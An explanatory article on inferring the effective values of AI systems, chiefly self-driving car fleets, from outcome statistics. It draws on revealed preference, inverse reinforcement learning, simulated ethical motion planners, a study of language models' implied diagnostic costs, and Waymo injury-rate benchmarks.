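# Reading an AI system's effective values from fleet-level outcome statistics

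## What "effective values" are and why outcomes might show them

A self-driving car in the middle lane of a city street may have a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Its software has to position the car somewhere between them, and thirty centimetres more room for the truck means thirty centimetres less for the cyclist. Nearly every pass ends without contact wherever the car drives, but a company may run thousands of cars on the same software. Over millions of passes, some cyclists and some people in cars and trucks will be injured, and who they are depends on the lane position the software chooses.

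The *effective values* of an AI system are the relative weights on different people's outcomes, or on different kinds of outcome, that best describe what its decisions do, regardless of what its makers say or wrote into it. Hiring tools screen applicants, health-care scores pick out patients for extra help, social media feeds rank posts, and chatbots answer some requests and refuse others. Each of these systems makes many small decisions, and outsiders can sometimes obtain records of the results. Someone with those records might be able to infer the weights without seeing the code or relying on the maker's claims.

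The object of study is the *fleet*, meaning all deployed copies of one system, which count as a single decision-maker as long as they run the same version. The version matters because an average over two versions with different lane positions would describe neither. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, asks manufacturers to show that each new model or update does no more harm than conventional driving, and does not accept an average over all of a developer's cars.

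A *trade-off weight* is how much of one harm or benefit the system accepts in exchange for one unit of another. Governments publish such numbers for their own decisions. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites two that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. A planner who used both would treat one death as equal to about 707,000 hours of delay. A car that drives a little faster past a school also trades added risk for saved time, whether or not anyone has calculated the weight.

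### Stated values, programmed values and intentions

A company's *stated values* are the principles it publishes, such as a promise to put the safety of all road users first. That promise is consistent with almost any lane position a car could take, because it leaves open how to weigh risk to a cyclist against risk to a passenger.

*Programmed values* are more definite. They are the numbers in a cost function, the formula by which software adds up a penalty for each bad thing an option might lead to and then picks the option with the lowest total. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent of 2015, in which a car waiting behind a truck considers changing lanes for a better view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and the loss of a camera's current view 10. The software multiplies each magnitude by its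 probability, so a 0.001% chance of hitting the pedestrian costs 1 point and a 0.01% chance of the oncoming collision costs 2. (The figures are illustrations, and Goodall warns that they may not match anything in use.)

The table gives a trade-off weight of five to one between the two collisions, but the cars' behaviour on the road may imply a different one. Suppose the software underestimates by a factor of five how often pedestrians step out. Its cars will then drive as if the two magnitudes were equal, and an outsider who fitted weights to their behaviour would get one to one. A system whose behaviour comes from machine learning may have no table to read. Goodall considers explicit risk calculations better than such black boxes in one respect, because investigators can trace and adjust the numbers. Where they can't, outcomes are one of the few things they can still examine.

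Effective values need not match anyone's intentions either. Heavy vehicles do more damage in a crash, so an engineer might program a self-driving car to keep a longer distance behind them. Goodall points out that the fleet could then crash disproportionately often with small, cheap cars. If poorer people own most of those cars, a measure intended only to improve safety would shift harm onto them.

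Sometimes nobody forms an intention about the weights. Dolgov and Urmson (2014), in *Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning*, a patent application from Google, describe software that keeps extra distance from trucks because they wobble, and from cyclists because hitting one has worse consequences. The software gives each distance a weight, which determines how strongly each neighbour affects the car's path. They suggest that the distances could come from observing how people drive. But human driving has its own effective values. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians at crosswalks as passed white ones, and the Black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. Few drivers would state such a priority, but software that copied their driving would reproduce it.

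The term "effective values" therefore doesn't imply that a system wants anything. A bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some off-road vehicles, has no desires, but it affects who is hurt worse in a collision. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note that many regulators banned bull bars because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and the passengers of other vehicles, and ask whether trade-offs inside driving software call for similar treatment.

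The philosopher James Moor calls a machine an "implicit ethical agent" if its actions have ethical effects and its makers only constrain it to avoid bad outcomes. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) applies the term to cars that simply try not to crash. Such a car has no ethics in its code and no basis for choosing between kinds of harm when a crash is unavoidable. In ordinary traffic it still makes that choice in effect, because every lane position distributes risk in some way. The Commission report's glossary reserves the word "agent" for human beings, who act on intentions, beliefs and desires. The definition of effective values is compatible with that usage.

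### From the trolley problem to the statistical trolley

The idea grew out of the ethics of automated driving, where the trolley problem was the standard example for years. In Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the version for cars, software must choose between a child in the road and the car's own passenger. Goodall lists the usual objections: real situations offer more than two options, outcomes are uncertain, sensors are fallible, and hardly any driver ever meets such a case. He thinks the example is useful for testing intuitions but represents the whole subject poorly, because critics who find it silly can then dismiss the subject too.

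Goodall proposes risk management instead, which is used to plan for reactor accidents and floods. It multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people counts as one expected death. When engineers apply this to driving, the ethical choices shift from rare emergencies to ordinary settings, such as where the car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows. Goodall argues that once software fixes those settings, any imbalance in crash risk becomes a corresponding increase in actual crashes. In the words of the article in The Conversation, "Algorithms become policy". In his example, an automated car has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and software that minimises total expected harm moves it away from the truck. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer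 crashes than the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to the exchange.

A *statistical trolley* is a choice that shifts small risks between people and must be repeated millions of times before it becomes a choice about who is harmed. The idea is most closely associated with the 2019 paper by Bonnefon and colleagues. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

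Both programs cut deaths from 100 to 20 and leave each group better off than before. Both would therefore pass the Commission report's test that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. But of the 80 lives saved, 15 are cyclists' under Program A and only one is under Program B. A regulator who looked only at total deaths would miss this difference in whom the programs favour.

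In their chapter on moral psychology, Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car with two pedestrian deaths for every passenger death and another with seven, and ask whether society would accept the second. The ratio alone is ambiguous, so the comparison with a common starting point matters. A manufacturer could move from the first figure to the second by fitting much better airbags, which would reduce passenger deaths without any more pedestrians dying.

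Simulations show that a design setting can move risk between people roughly as the argument requires. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a motion planner through 683 traffic scenarios, setting it to minimise the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Switching from the car's own risk to the average lowered the risk score of each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%, and raised the car's own by between 7.5% and 8.7%. Minimising only the other road users' risk gave the worst overall result because it raised the car's risk so much. The scores come from the same kind of risk model that the planner was minimising, and nobody was hurt in the simulations, so the results show that the setting redistributes estimated risk, but not that injuries would follow in the same proportions.

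The statistical trolley treats rare collisions as certainties, given enough repetitions, and counts the casualties. This leaves out the trade-off between the probability of a crash and its severity. Lane position affects both, and a position that makes crashes less likely can make them more severe. Suppose one setting leads to ten collisions with cyclists per million passes, one of them fatal, while another leads to two, also with one death. The first setting injures nine survivors and the second injures one, so someone choosing between them has to weigh frequent mild crashes against rare grave ones. Expected deaths may not be the right measure even for deaths, since Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply, rather than proportionally, as death becomes more likely. Recovering a fleet's weights from its outcomes therefore requires recording both how often crashes happened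 and how bad each one was, and even then a single number per death may describe the fleet's decisions poorly.

### The inference in four premises

The step from a fleet's statistics to its effective values rests on four premises:

1. The outcomes reflect the system's decisions.
2. The decisions reflect weights.
3. The observer knows the exposure (how many opportunities there were for each outcome) and the alternatives (what else the system could have done).
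4. There are enough events to tell a pattern from chance.

Any of the four premises can fail, but if all of them hold, an observer can look for the weights that would make the fleet's choices the best ones available and call those weights the fleet's effective values.

If a human driver runs a red light and hits a stationary robotaxi, the resulting injury goes on the fleet's record whatever the software's weights are. Even in simulation, outcomes can fail to reflect the software's decisions. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares an "ethical" planner that takes everyone's risk into account, a "selfish" one that minimises only the car's risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. The ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and put much less risk on others, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians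 and cyclists. The harm in the simulated accidents did not closely match those risks, which the paper attributes to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Someone who saw only the accidents would have had trouble telling what the planners were built to do.

The link from decisions to weights is even weaker. A car may pass close to cyclists because its software gives their safety little weight or because its sensors detect them late, and the crash record can look the same. Leaving cyclists extra room is no easier to interpret. In the Commission report, Bonnefon and colleagues discuss cars that do this because cyclists suffer more than their share of harm for the time they spend on the road. They describe it as correcting an inequality that human driving has helped to create, and deny that it would mean placing greater value on cyclists' safety. Even software that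 counted every death equally would leave cyclists more room, because a cyclist is more likely to die than a car occupant in the same collision.

If a lane is so narrow that only one position is legal, a car has no alternative, and its position reveals nothing about its values. Exposure causes more trouble in practice. The Commission report lists the reasons: companies tend to test in good weather, drivers switch on partial automation mainly on motorways (where crash rates are low anyway), new cars have safety features unrelated to automation, many crashes go unrecorded, and investigators may not know whether the automation was on. It also warned in 2020 that conclusive figures on deaths and injuries might take decades, because such events are rare and there were few automated cars. Robotaxis have since driven far more miles than the report could draw on, but the rarer the injury, the more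 the warning still applies.

### A worked example

A hypothetical self-driving fleet has driven 20 million miles in one city and injured 12 cyclists and 8 of its own occupants. Its *exposure* is the miles driven. For a hiring tool, exposure would be applicants screened, and for a chatbot, conversations held. The *rate* is the number of events divided by exposure, here 0.6 injured cyclists and 0.4 injured occupants per million miles. The *benchmark* is the rate expected from a comparison group, such as human drivers in the same city, who in this example injure 1 cyclist and 2 occupants per million miles. The *rate ratio* is the fleet's rate divided by the benchmark.

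| | Injuries in 20 million miles | Fleet rate per million miles | Benchmark rate | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 12 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.31 to 1.05 |
| Occupants | 8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.39 |

The fleet appears to be safer for everybody, but it has cut injuries by 80% for passengers and by only 40% for cyclists. This difference could mean that the software favours its passengers, but it doesn't prove it.

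Chance may account for part of the gap. If the same fleet drove another 20 million miles in the same conditions, it would probably not injure exactly 12 cyclists again. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 such repetitions. For a count of 12, the interval is roughly 6 to 21, which gives a rate ratio for cyclists of 0.31 to 1.05 (taking the benchmark as exact). The upper end is just above 1, so these figures do not quite rule out that the fleet is no safer for cyclists than human drivers. For occupants, the whole interval is well below 1.

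A *confounder* is something other than the system's priorities that affects the outcomes and differs between the groups being compared. Suppose the fleet works mainly downtown, where a car meets twice as many cyclists per mile as in the city as a whole. Human drivers on those streets would injure about 2 cyclists per million miles. Against that benchmark, the ratio for cyclists drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the occupants' figures stay the same, most of the apparent favour towards passengers disappears, even though the software and the injuries have not changed. Driving ten times the miles would not have exposed the mistake of using the citywide benchmark, because the interval would have narrowed around the incorrect ratio of 0.6.

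## Working back from choices to the weights behind them

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, which they call *revealed preference*. If a commuter pays a $5 toll to save half an hour, the half-hour must be worth at least $5 to her. The inference works only if the economist knows that the free road was open and how much slower it would have been. The same reasoning can recover the weights behind a machine's choices. Lane position is a convenient first case because a single number describes the choice.

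### The weight formula

A self-driving car is passing a cyclist on its right, with other traffic on its left. Let x be the distance it keeps from the cyclist, R_c(x) the number of cyclists injured per million passes at that distance, and R_o(x) the number of the car's own occupants injured. As x grows, R_c falls, and R_o rises because the car gets closer to the other traffic. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path. If it gives a cyclist's injury the weight w_c and an occupant's injury the weight w_o, it picks the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

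w_c · R_c(x) + w_o · R_o(x)

At the best position, a very small move in either direction leaves the sum unchanged, because whatever it takes off one term it adds to the other. In symbols, w_c · R_c′(x) + w_o · R_o′(x) = 0, where R_c′ and R_o′ are the slopes of the two risk curves, or how fast each risk changes as the car moves over. Rearranging gives the ratio of the weights:

w_c / w_o = −R_o′(x) / R_c′(x)

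Suppose that moving another 10 cm away from the cyclist would prevent three cyclist injuries and cause one occupant injury per million passes. A planner that weighted all injuries equally would make the move. If this planner keeps its current distance because that distance is optimal under its weights, it gives a cyclist's injury one third the weight of an occupant's.

Turning down a step of 10 cm shows only that the ratio is one third or less. If a kerb or a solid line stops the car from moving over, staying put doesn't show even that, because the planner might have made the move on an open road. The formula gives the effective weights if it uses real injury rates, and the programmed weights if it uses the software's own risk estimates.

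### Equal injuries, different weights

Injury totals alone aren't enough to calculate this ratio. The formula needs the slopes, which describe what would have happened if the car had driven somewhere else, and the totals cover only the places where it did drive. Two hypothetical fleets in different cities could each injure 12 cyclists and 8 occupants per million passes and still have different ratios.

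| Injuries per million passes (cyclists / occupants) | 10 cm closer to the cyclist | Actual position | 10 cm further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 16 / 7 | 12 / 8 | 9 / 9 |
| Fleet B | 13 / 6 | 12 / 8 | 11 / 11 |

Fleet A could have spared three more cyclists at the cost of injuring one more occupant and didn't, so it weighs a cyclist's injury at no more than a third of an occupant's. It did give cyclists the previous 10 cm, which spared four of them for one occupant injured, so the weight is at least a quarter. Fleet B accepted two injured occupants to spare one cyclist but not three, so it weighs a cyclist's injury at two to three times an occupant's. Perhaps its city has narrow streets full of oncoming trucks, so that every centimetre given to a cyclist puts occupants in much more danger.

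The two fleets' weights differ by a factor of at least six, but we couldn't infer this from the totals. Fleet A would have hurt fewer people overall (18 instead of 20) if it had kept further from cyclists, while Fleet B would have hurt fewer (19 instead of 20) if it had driven closer to them.

An auditor can't reliably find out what the other positions would have done by comparing passes where a car happened to leave more room with those where it left less. *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter, 2006) explains the problem using the example of speed. Driving faster causes deaths, but people also drive faster on roads that are safe to begin with. These effects offset each other, and across American roads the net relation between speed and deaths is close to zero, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous speed is. Similarly, if driving software leaves extra room where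 cyclists are most at risk, the wide passes might end in injury as often as the narrow ones.

To estimate the risk curves, the auditor needs a change in the cars' position that has nothing to do with how dangerous a particular street is, such as a software update that moves every car 10 cm to the left. The updated fleet would count as a new decision-maker, but the curves depend mainly on the streets and the traffic, so comparing injuries before and after the update could still help.

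### Values of life inferred from speed limits

In 1987, the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. The limit on urban interstates did not change. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, treated each state's decision as a choice between saving time and saving lives.

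They found that the new limit raised speeds by about 3.5%, or 2 miles per hour (the version published in 2004 gives 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour). Fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for every additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third of that amount.

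This is an upper bound on the value that those states put on a life. A state that accepted the trade must have thought the time worth more than the lives, but it might also have accepted less time saved per life lost. A choice to spend money to save lives gives a lower bound. Ashenfelter's example is the 1972 American decision to pay for kidney dialysis for patients under 65. Dialysis costs roughly $50,000 a year and keeps people with kidney failure alive, so the decision implies that a year of life is worth at least that much. To estimate the value itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modelled which states adopted the higher limit and why. Most of the resulting estimates were below $1.54 million, but they were very imprecise.

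The values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015 equate one death with about 707,000 hours of travel time. The states that raised their speed limits had accepted one death for fewer than a fifth as many hours saved. This shows how much a weight inferred from conduct can differ from one in an official document, though it doesn't show hypocrisy, because the two figures are nearly three decades apart.

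Ashenfelter raises two further difficulties that also apply to machines. The first is whether a decision reveals the preferences of the typical voter or only those of the people who made it. This matters less for a fleet, since effective values describe the decisions, whoever made them. The second is whether the people choosing knew the risks. A legislature that expected the new limit to cause hardly any deaths did not knowingly trade a life for 125,000 hours. Ashenfelter suggests that even a misinformed choice can reveal a trade-off, provided the analyst knows which risk assessments the choosers relied on. For a self-driving car, those would be the risk estimates its software calculated at the time.

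### Many sets of weights can fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists work on a closely related problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the software learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a basic obstacle in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Any observed behaviour would be optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy.

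*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why choices don't uniquely determine the weights behind them, and all three apply to the car and the cyclist. If both weights are zero, every lane position is equally good, so whichever one the car chose is optimal. If both weights double, the best position stays the same, which is why the formula gives only a ratio. The observed behaviour may also be too limited to distinguish between two candidate sets of weights, as with Fleet A, whose choices fit every ratio between a quarter and a third.

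A less obvious kind of ambiguity arises in decisions that unfold over time. Suppose the car's software adds 50 points to a route's score for entering the middle lane and subtracts 50 for leaving it. If later rewards aren't discounted, the two cancel over a trip that starts and ends outside that lane, so the best route doesn't change. Someone reading the code might think the software favored the middle lane, but the car's driving would show no sign of the 50 points. Researchers call such additions potential shaping.

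*Identifiability* is whether the data, however plentiful, could single out one set of weights. The weights become harder to identify with every kind of outcome the planner cares about. Suppose moving 10 cm further from the cyclist spares three cyclist injuries and adds one occupant injury, as before, but also adds 2,000 hours of delay per million passes (about seven seconds a pass), because the car has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. The car stays where it is. Perhaps a cyclist's injury counts for a third of an occupant's and delay counts for nothing, or perhaps the two injuries count equally and 1,000 hours of delay count as much as one injury. Both sets of weights put the car in the same place, so another billion passes on that street would not distinguish them.

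A different street might distinguish the two sets of weights. If moving over there took no extra time, a planner with the first set would still stop where the trade was three cyclist injuries for one occupant injury, while a planner with the second set would continue until it was one for one. Each street gives one equation, and three kinds of outcome have two unknown ratios between their weights, so the auditor needs at least two streets with different trade-offs.

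Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version of this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), for agents that get some reward for keeping their choices random. Even perfect knowledge of how such an agent behaves in one environment does not determine its reward function, but observing its behavior in sufficiently different environments can, if the reward function stays the same. A fleet that drives in many cities is therefore a better subject than one that drives a single route, as long as its software is the same everywhere.

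Without such variety, researchers have to add assumptions. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. This yields a single answer but gives no reason to think it is the true one. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly add constraints until only one reward function is left. An auditor who does this should say which constraints determined the result, since a different set might have produced different values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes inferring rewards from behavior as an ill-posed problem.

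### Language models: stated and implied costs

A researcher can ask a language model for its choice, its beliefs and its own account of its priorities, which wasn't possible with speed limits. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnosis, using cases about structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

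For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the disease was present. In a separate prompt, they asked it to decide whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions: one for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), one for a false negative (missing a sick one) and one for deferring.

Inferring the weights behind a model's choices requires knowing the probabilities it assigned. If a model never defers and treats a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive, it should diagnose a disease in anyone with more than a 10% chance of having it. Diagnosing a patient with a 20% chance would fit that nine-to-one ratio. But if the model had actually put the patient's chance at 60%, weighting the two errors equally would explain the diagnosis just as well.

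Real decisions are never perfectly consistent, so Yamin and colleagues used a *discrete choice model*, a standard tool in economics that allows for some randomness. In their version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), so actions with lower expected costs are more likely but not certain. Multiplying all the costs and the amount of randomness by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so again only ratios can be identified. For comparison, the researchers also asked each AI model directly what costs it would use.

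The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best action under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

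The models' stated preferences mostly didn't match the ones their decisions implied. When asked, the models tended to rate a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient rather than the task in general didn't reliably help. The mismatch was most extreme for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the weights it reported matched none of its decisions and the weights fitted to its decisions matched 98.6%.

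The fitted costs have a built-in advantage over the reported ones because they were derived from the decisions themselves. A high match can also be less impressive than it looks. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring will match that pattern.

A harder test is whether the fitted costs predict anything new. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions, measured by those costs, if the model fully adopted them. Predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, which is far from perfect but hard to explain if the fitted costs were meaningless. When the researchers substituted the costs that the models seemed to use after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. The second figure relies on decisions made after the instruction,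 so it is not a forecast, but it suggests that most of the error came from models only partly adopting the costs they were given. GPT-5's implied ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

The same approach failed for probabilities. Yamin and colleagues put a more accurate probability into the prompt and predicted the improvement, assuming the model's implied weights would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was slightly negative, at −0.26. Adding a probability had made the models more decisive, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. So factual information changed the implied weights, even without any instruction about priorities. In a fleet of chatbots, customers deploy the same model with thousands of different prompts, so the weights that describe it under one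 prompt may not describe it under another.

Errors in the reported probabilities seem to be a smaller worry. Random noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. But this test wouldn't reveal systematic errors. If a model consistently reported lower probabilities than it acted on, the ratios would be biased.

### What crash rate would a reward function accept?

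For some systems the weights are available, but it is unclear what they mean in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to teach software to drive. They examined ten reward functions closely, and for nine of them could work out what crash rate would be acceptable under the function.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares three outcomes for a car: completing a trip, crashing halfway and staying parked. If a reward function ranks staying parked between the other two, then at some probability of success, setting out and staying parked have the same average score. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −900. At a 90% chance of success, the average score for setting out is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, the same as for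 staying parked. Nine completed trips and one half-trip make 95 km, so this reward function favors driving over staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 95 km.

Seven of the nine published functions scored a guaranteed crash above staying parked. The other two scored parking higher but still allowed very frequent crashes. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

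These were research projects, and one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software drove acceptably, so nobody had chosen the numbers as a considered judgment of how bad a crash is. A small crash penalty can also be defended on practical grounds, because with a large one, software that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

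Someone watching the finished cars on easy roads probably could not have detected such lax rewards. As long as finishing a trip scores higher than crashing halfway, a car that can avoid a crash will do so, whether the penalty is tiny or enormous. A reckless reward function and a cautious one can then produce the same clean record. The cars would behave differently in a snowstorm, when even a good driver might crash and the safe option is not to set out. Knox and colleagues note that human drivers sometimes make that choice. For an auditor, the trips that a fleet declines may therefore be more informative than thousands of uneventful ones.

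The calculation also works backwards, as with the speed limits. If the car in the example keeps setting out although it crashes once every 95 km, a crash must count as at most nine times as bad as a completed trip is good, both compared with staying at home. The weight on a crash could be much lower, because only staying at home would set a lower bound.

### Simulated planners with known weights

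Nobody knows the true weights of a commercial fleet, so inferences about them can't be checked. In a simulation, the researcher sets the weights and can observe their effects. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the detailed results of such an experiment, comparing "ethical", "selfish" and standard planners over 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

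Each planner generates many possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. For every planner, that cost includes factors such as speed and comfort. The standard planner has no explicit risk term, while the selfish planner adds the car's own risk. The ethical planner adds a weighted mix of three principles: keep the total risk low, keep risks equal between people, and keep the worst possible harm small, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey of 247 people: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. He also ran planners that each followed only one of the principles.

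The table shows the total harm from all the simulated collisions. Each person's harm in a collision is scored between 0 and 1 according to the chance of serious injury. Third parties include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car itself | Third parties | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
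| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical and selfish planners differed by only 2% in total harm, but under the selfish planner, harm to vulnerable road users was more than twice as high and harm to the car was slightly lower. Subtracting harm to vulnerable users from harm to all third parties gives the harm to people in other vehicles, which was higher under the ethical planner (4.23 against 3.16). So the ethical planner shifted harm from pedestrians and cyclists to its own car and people in other vehicles.

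The risks the planners estimated while driving followed a similar pattern. Among the hundred highest values for each group, the standard planner's were the worst for everyone, and the ethical planner's were the lowest for third parties and vulnerable users. The car's own average risk was about one and a half times as high under the ethical planner as under the selfish one (3.42 × 10⁻⁵ against 2.29 × 10⁻⁵).

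Geisslinger remarks that the difference between the planners is hardly noticeable when comparing their planned paths in a single scenario. This is what one would expect from the idea of a statistical trolley. But he also found scenarios in which the preferred paths under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. An auditor with a simulator could look for such scenarios, which should distinguish between candidate weights much faster than ordinary driving would.

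The experiment shows that different weights can affect who is harmed, but it also suggests that the weights are hard to infer from the harm. The ethical planner and the one that considered only total risk had quite different weights, yet their results in the table are almost the same. The planner that was designed only to limit the worst possible harm did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did. Anyone judging it by its accident record would conclude that it gave the worst-off little priority, which is the opposite of what Geisslinger had programmed.

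The size of the gap may also depend on the setup. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* gave the principles equal weights in its version of the comparison, and total harm to third parties was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. But there were so few accidents that a handful of collisions could account for the difference between the two versions.

A second group, Tolksdorf and colleagues, has since found a similar pattern with a different planner. In their simulations, a car that gave equal weight to its own risk and other people's took on slightly more estimated risk than a selfish car and reduced everyone else's. Geisslinger measured injury in simulated accidents instead of estimated risk, and found that switching the car from selfish to ethical raised its own harm by about 6% and lowered that of third parties by about 13%.

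Tolksdorf and colleagues also showed that a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in weights. Their software estimates how well other drivers can predict what the car is about to do. In one merging scenario, the researchers kept the weights equal and varied only that estimate. The car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the estimate was fairly high, but slowed down and merged behind both when it was lower. An onlooker might call the car pushy in the first case and considerate in the second, although its weights were the same in both.

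In both studies, the other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the test car. Real drivers brake, swerve and take advantage of a cautious vehicle. Leaving out those reactions can even make caution more dangerous in simulation, because traffic behind a slowing car does not slow down. The fixed traffic also distorts the comparison between victims. In Geisslinger's scenarios, only the test car could hit a wall or leave the road, which inflated its share of the harm. His risk model covered uncertainty about where others would go, but not failures to detect them.

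The simulations also provide information that an auditor of a real fleet would have to find out. Geisslinger's planners all faced the same 2,000 scenarios, so exposure was equal by design, and he could see what a different planner would have done in each one. He also knew which planner had produced which accidents. A proper test of the inference would hide the planners' identities and ask someone to recover their weights from the accident records alone.

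## Crash rates by who was hurt

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how far they drive. Its competitors publish few or no mileage figures, so most of what outsiders know about the injury rates of driverless fleets concerns Waymo.

By the end of June 2026, those cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. The company calculates that they had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Whether these percentages show that the software gives pedestrians the highest priority of the three groups and motorcyclists the lowest depends on how researchers calculate them.

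### Building the human benchmark

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers report far less, so a comparison must use a level of severity that both sets of records capture in the same way. Waymo uses four severity categories: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, an airbag deployment in the Waymo, and a serious injury or death. The first category includes injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo.

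A badly chosen measure of severity can create false differences. A tow, for example, doesn't reliably indicate a serious crash, because companies tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of the automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers'. When only tows of the other party's vehicle counted, no reversing crashes were left.

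The next step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. American police records average 1.8 vehicles per crash, so counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles can make a fleet look nearly twice as risky as it should.

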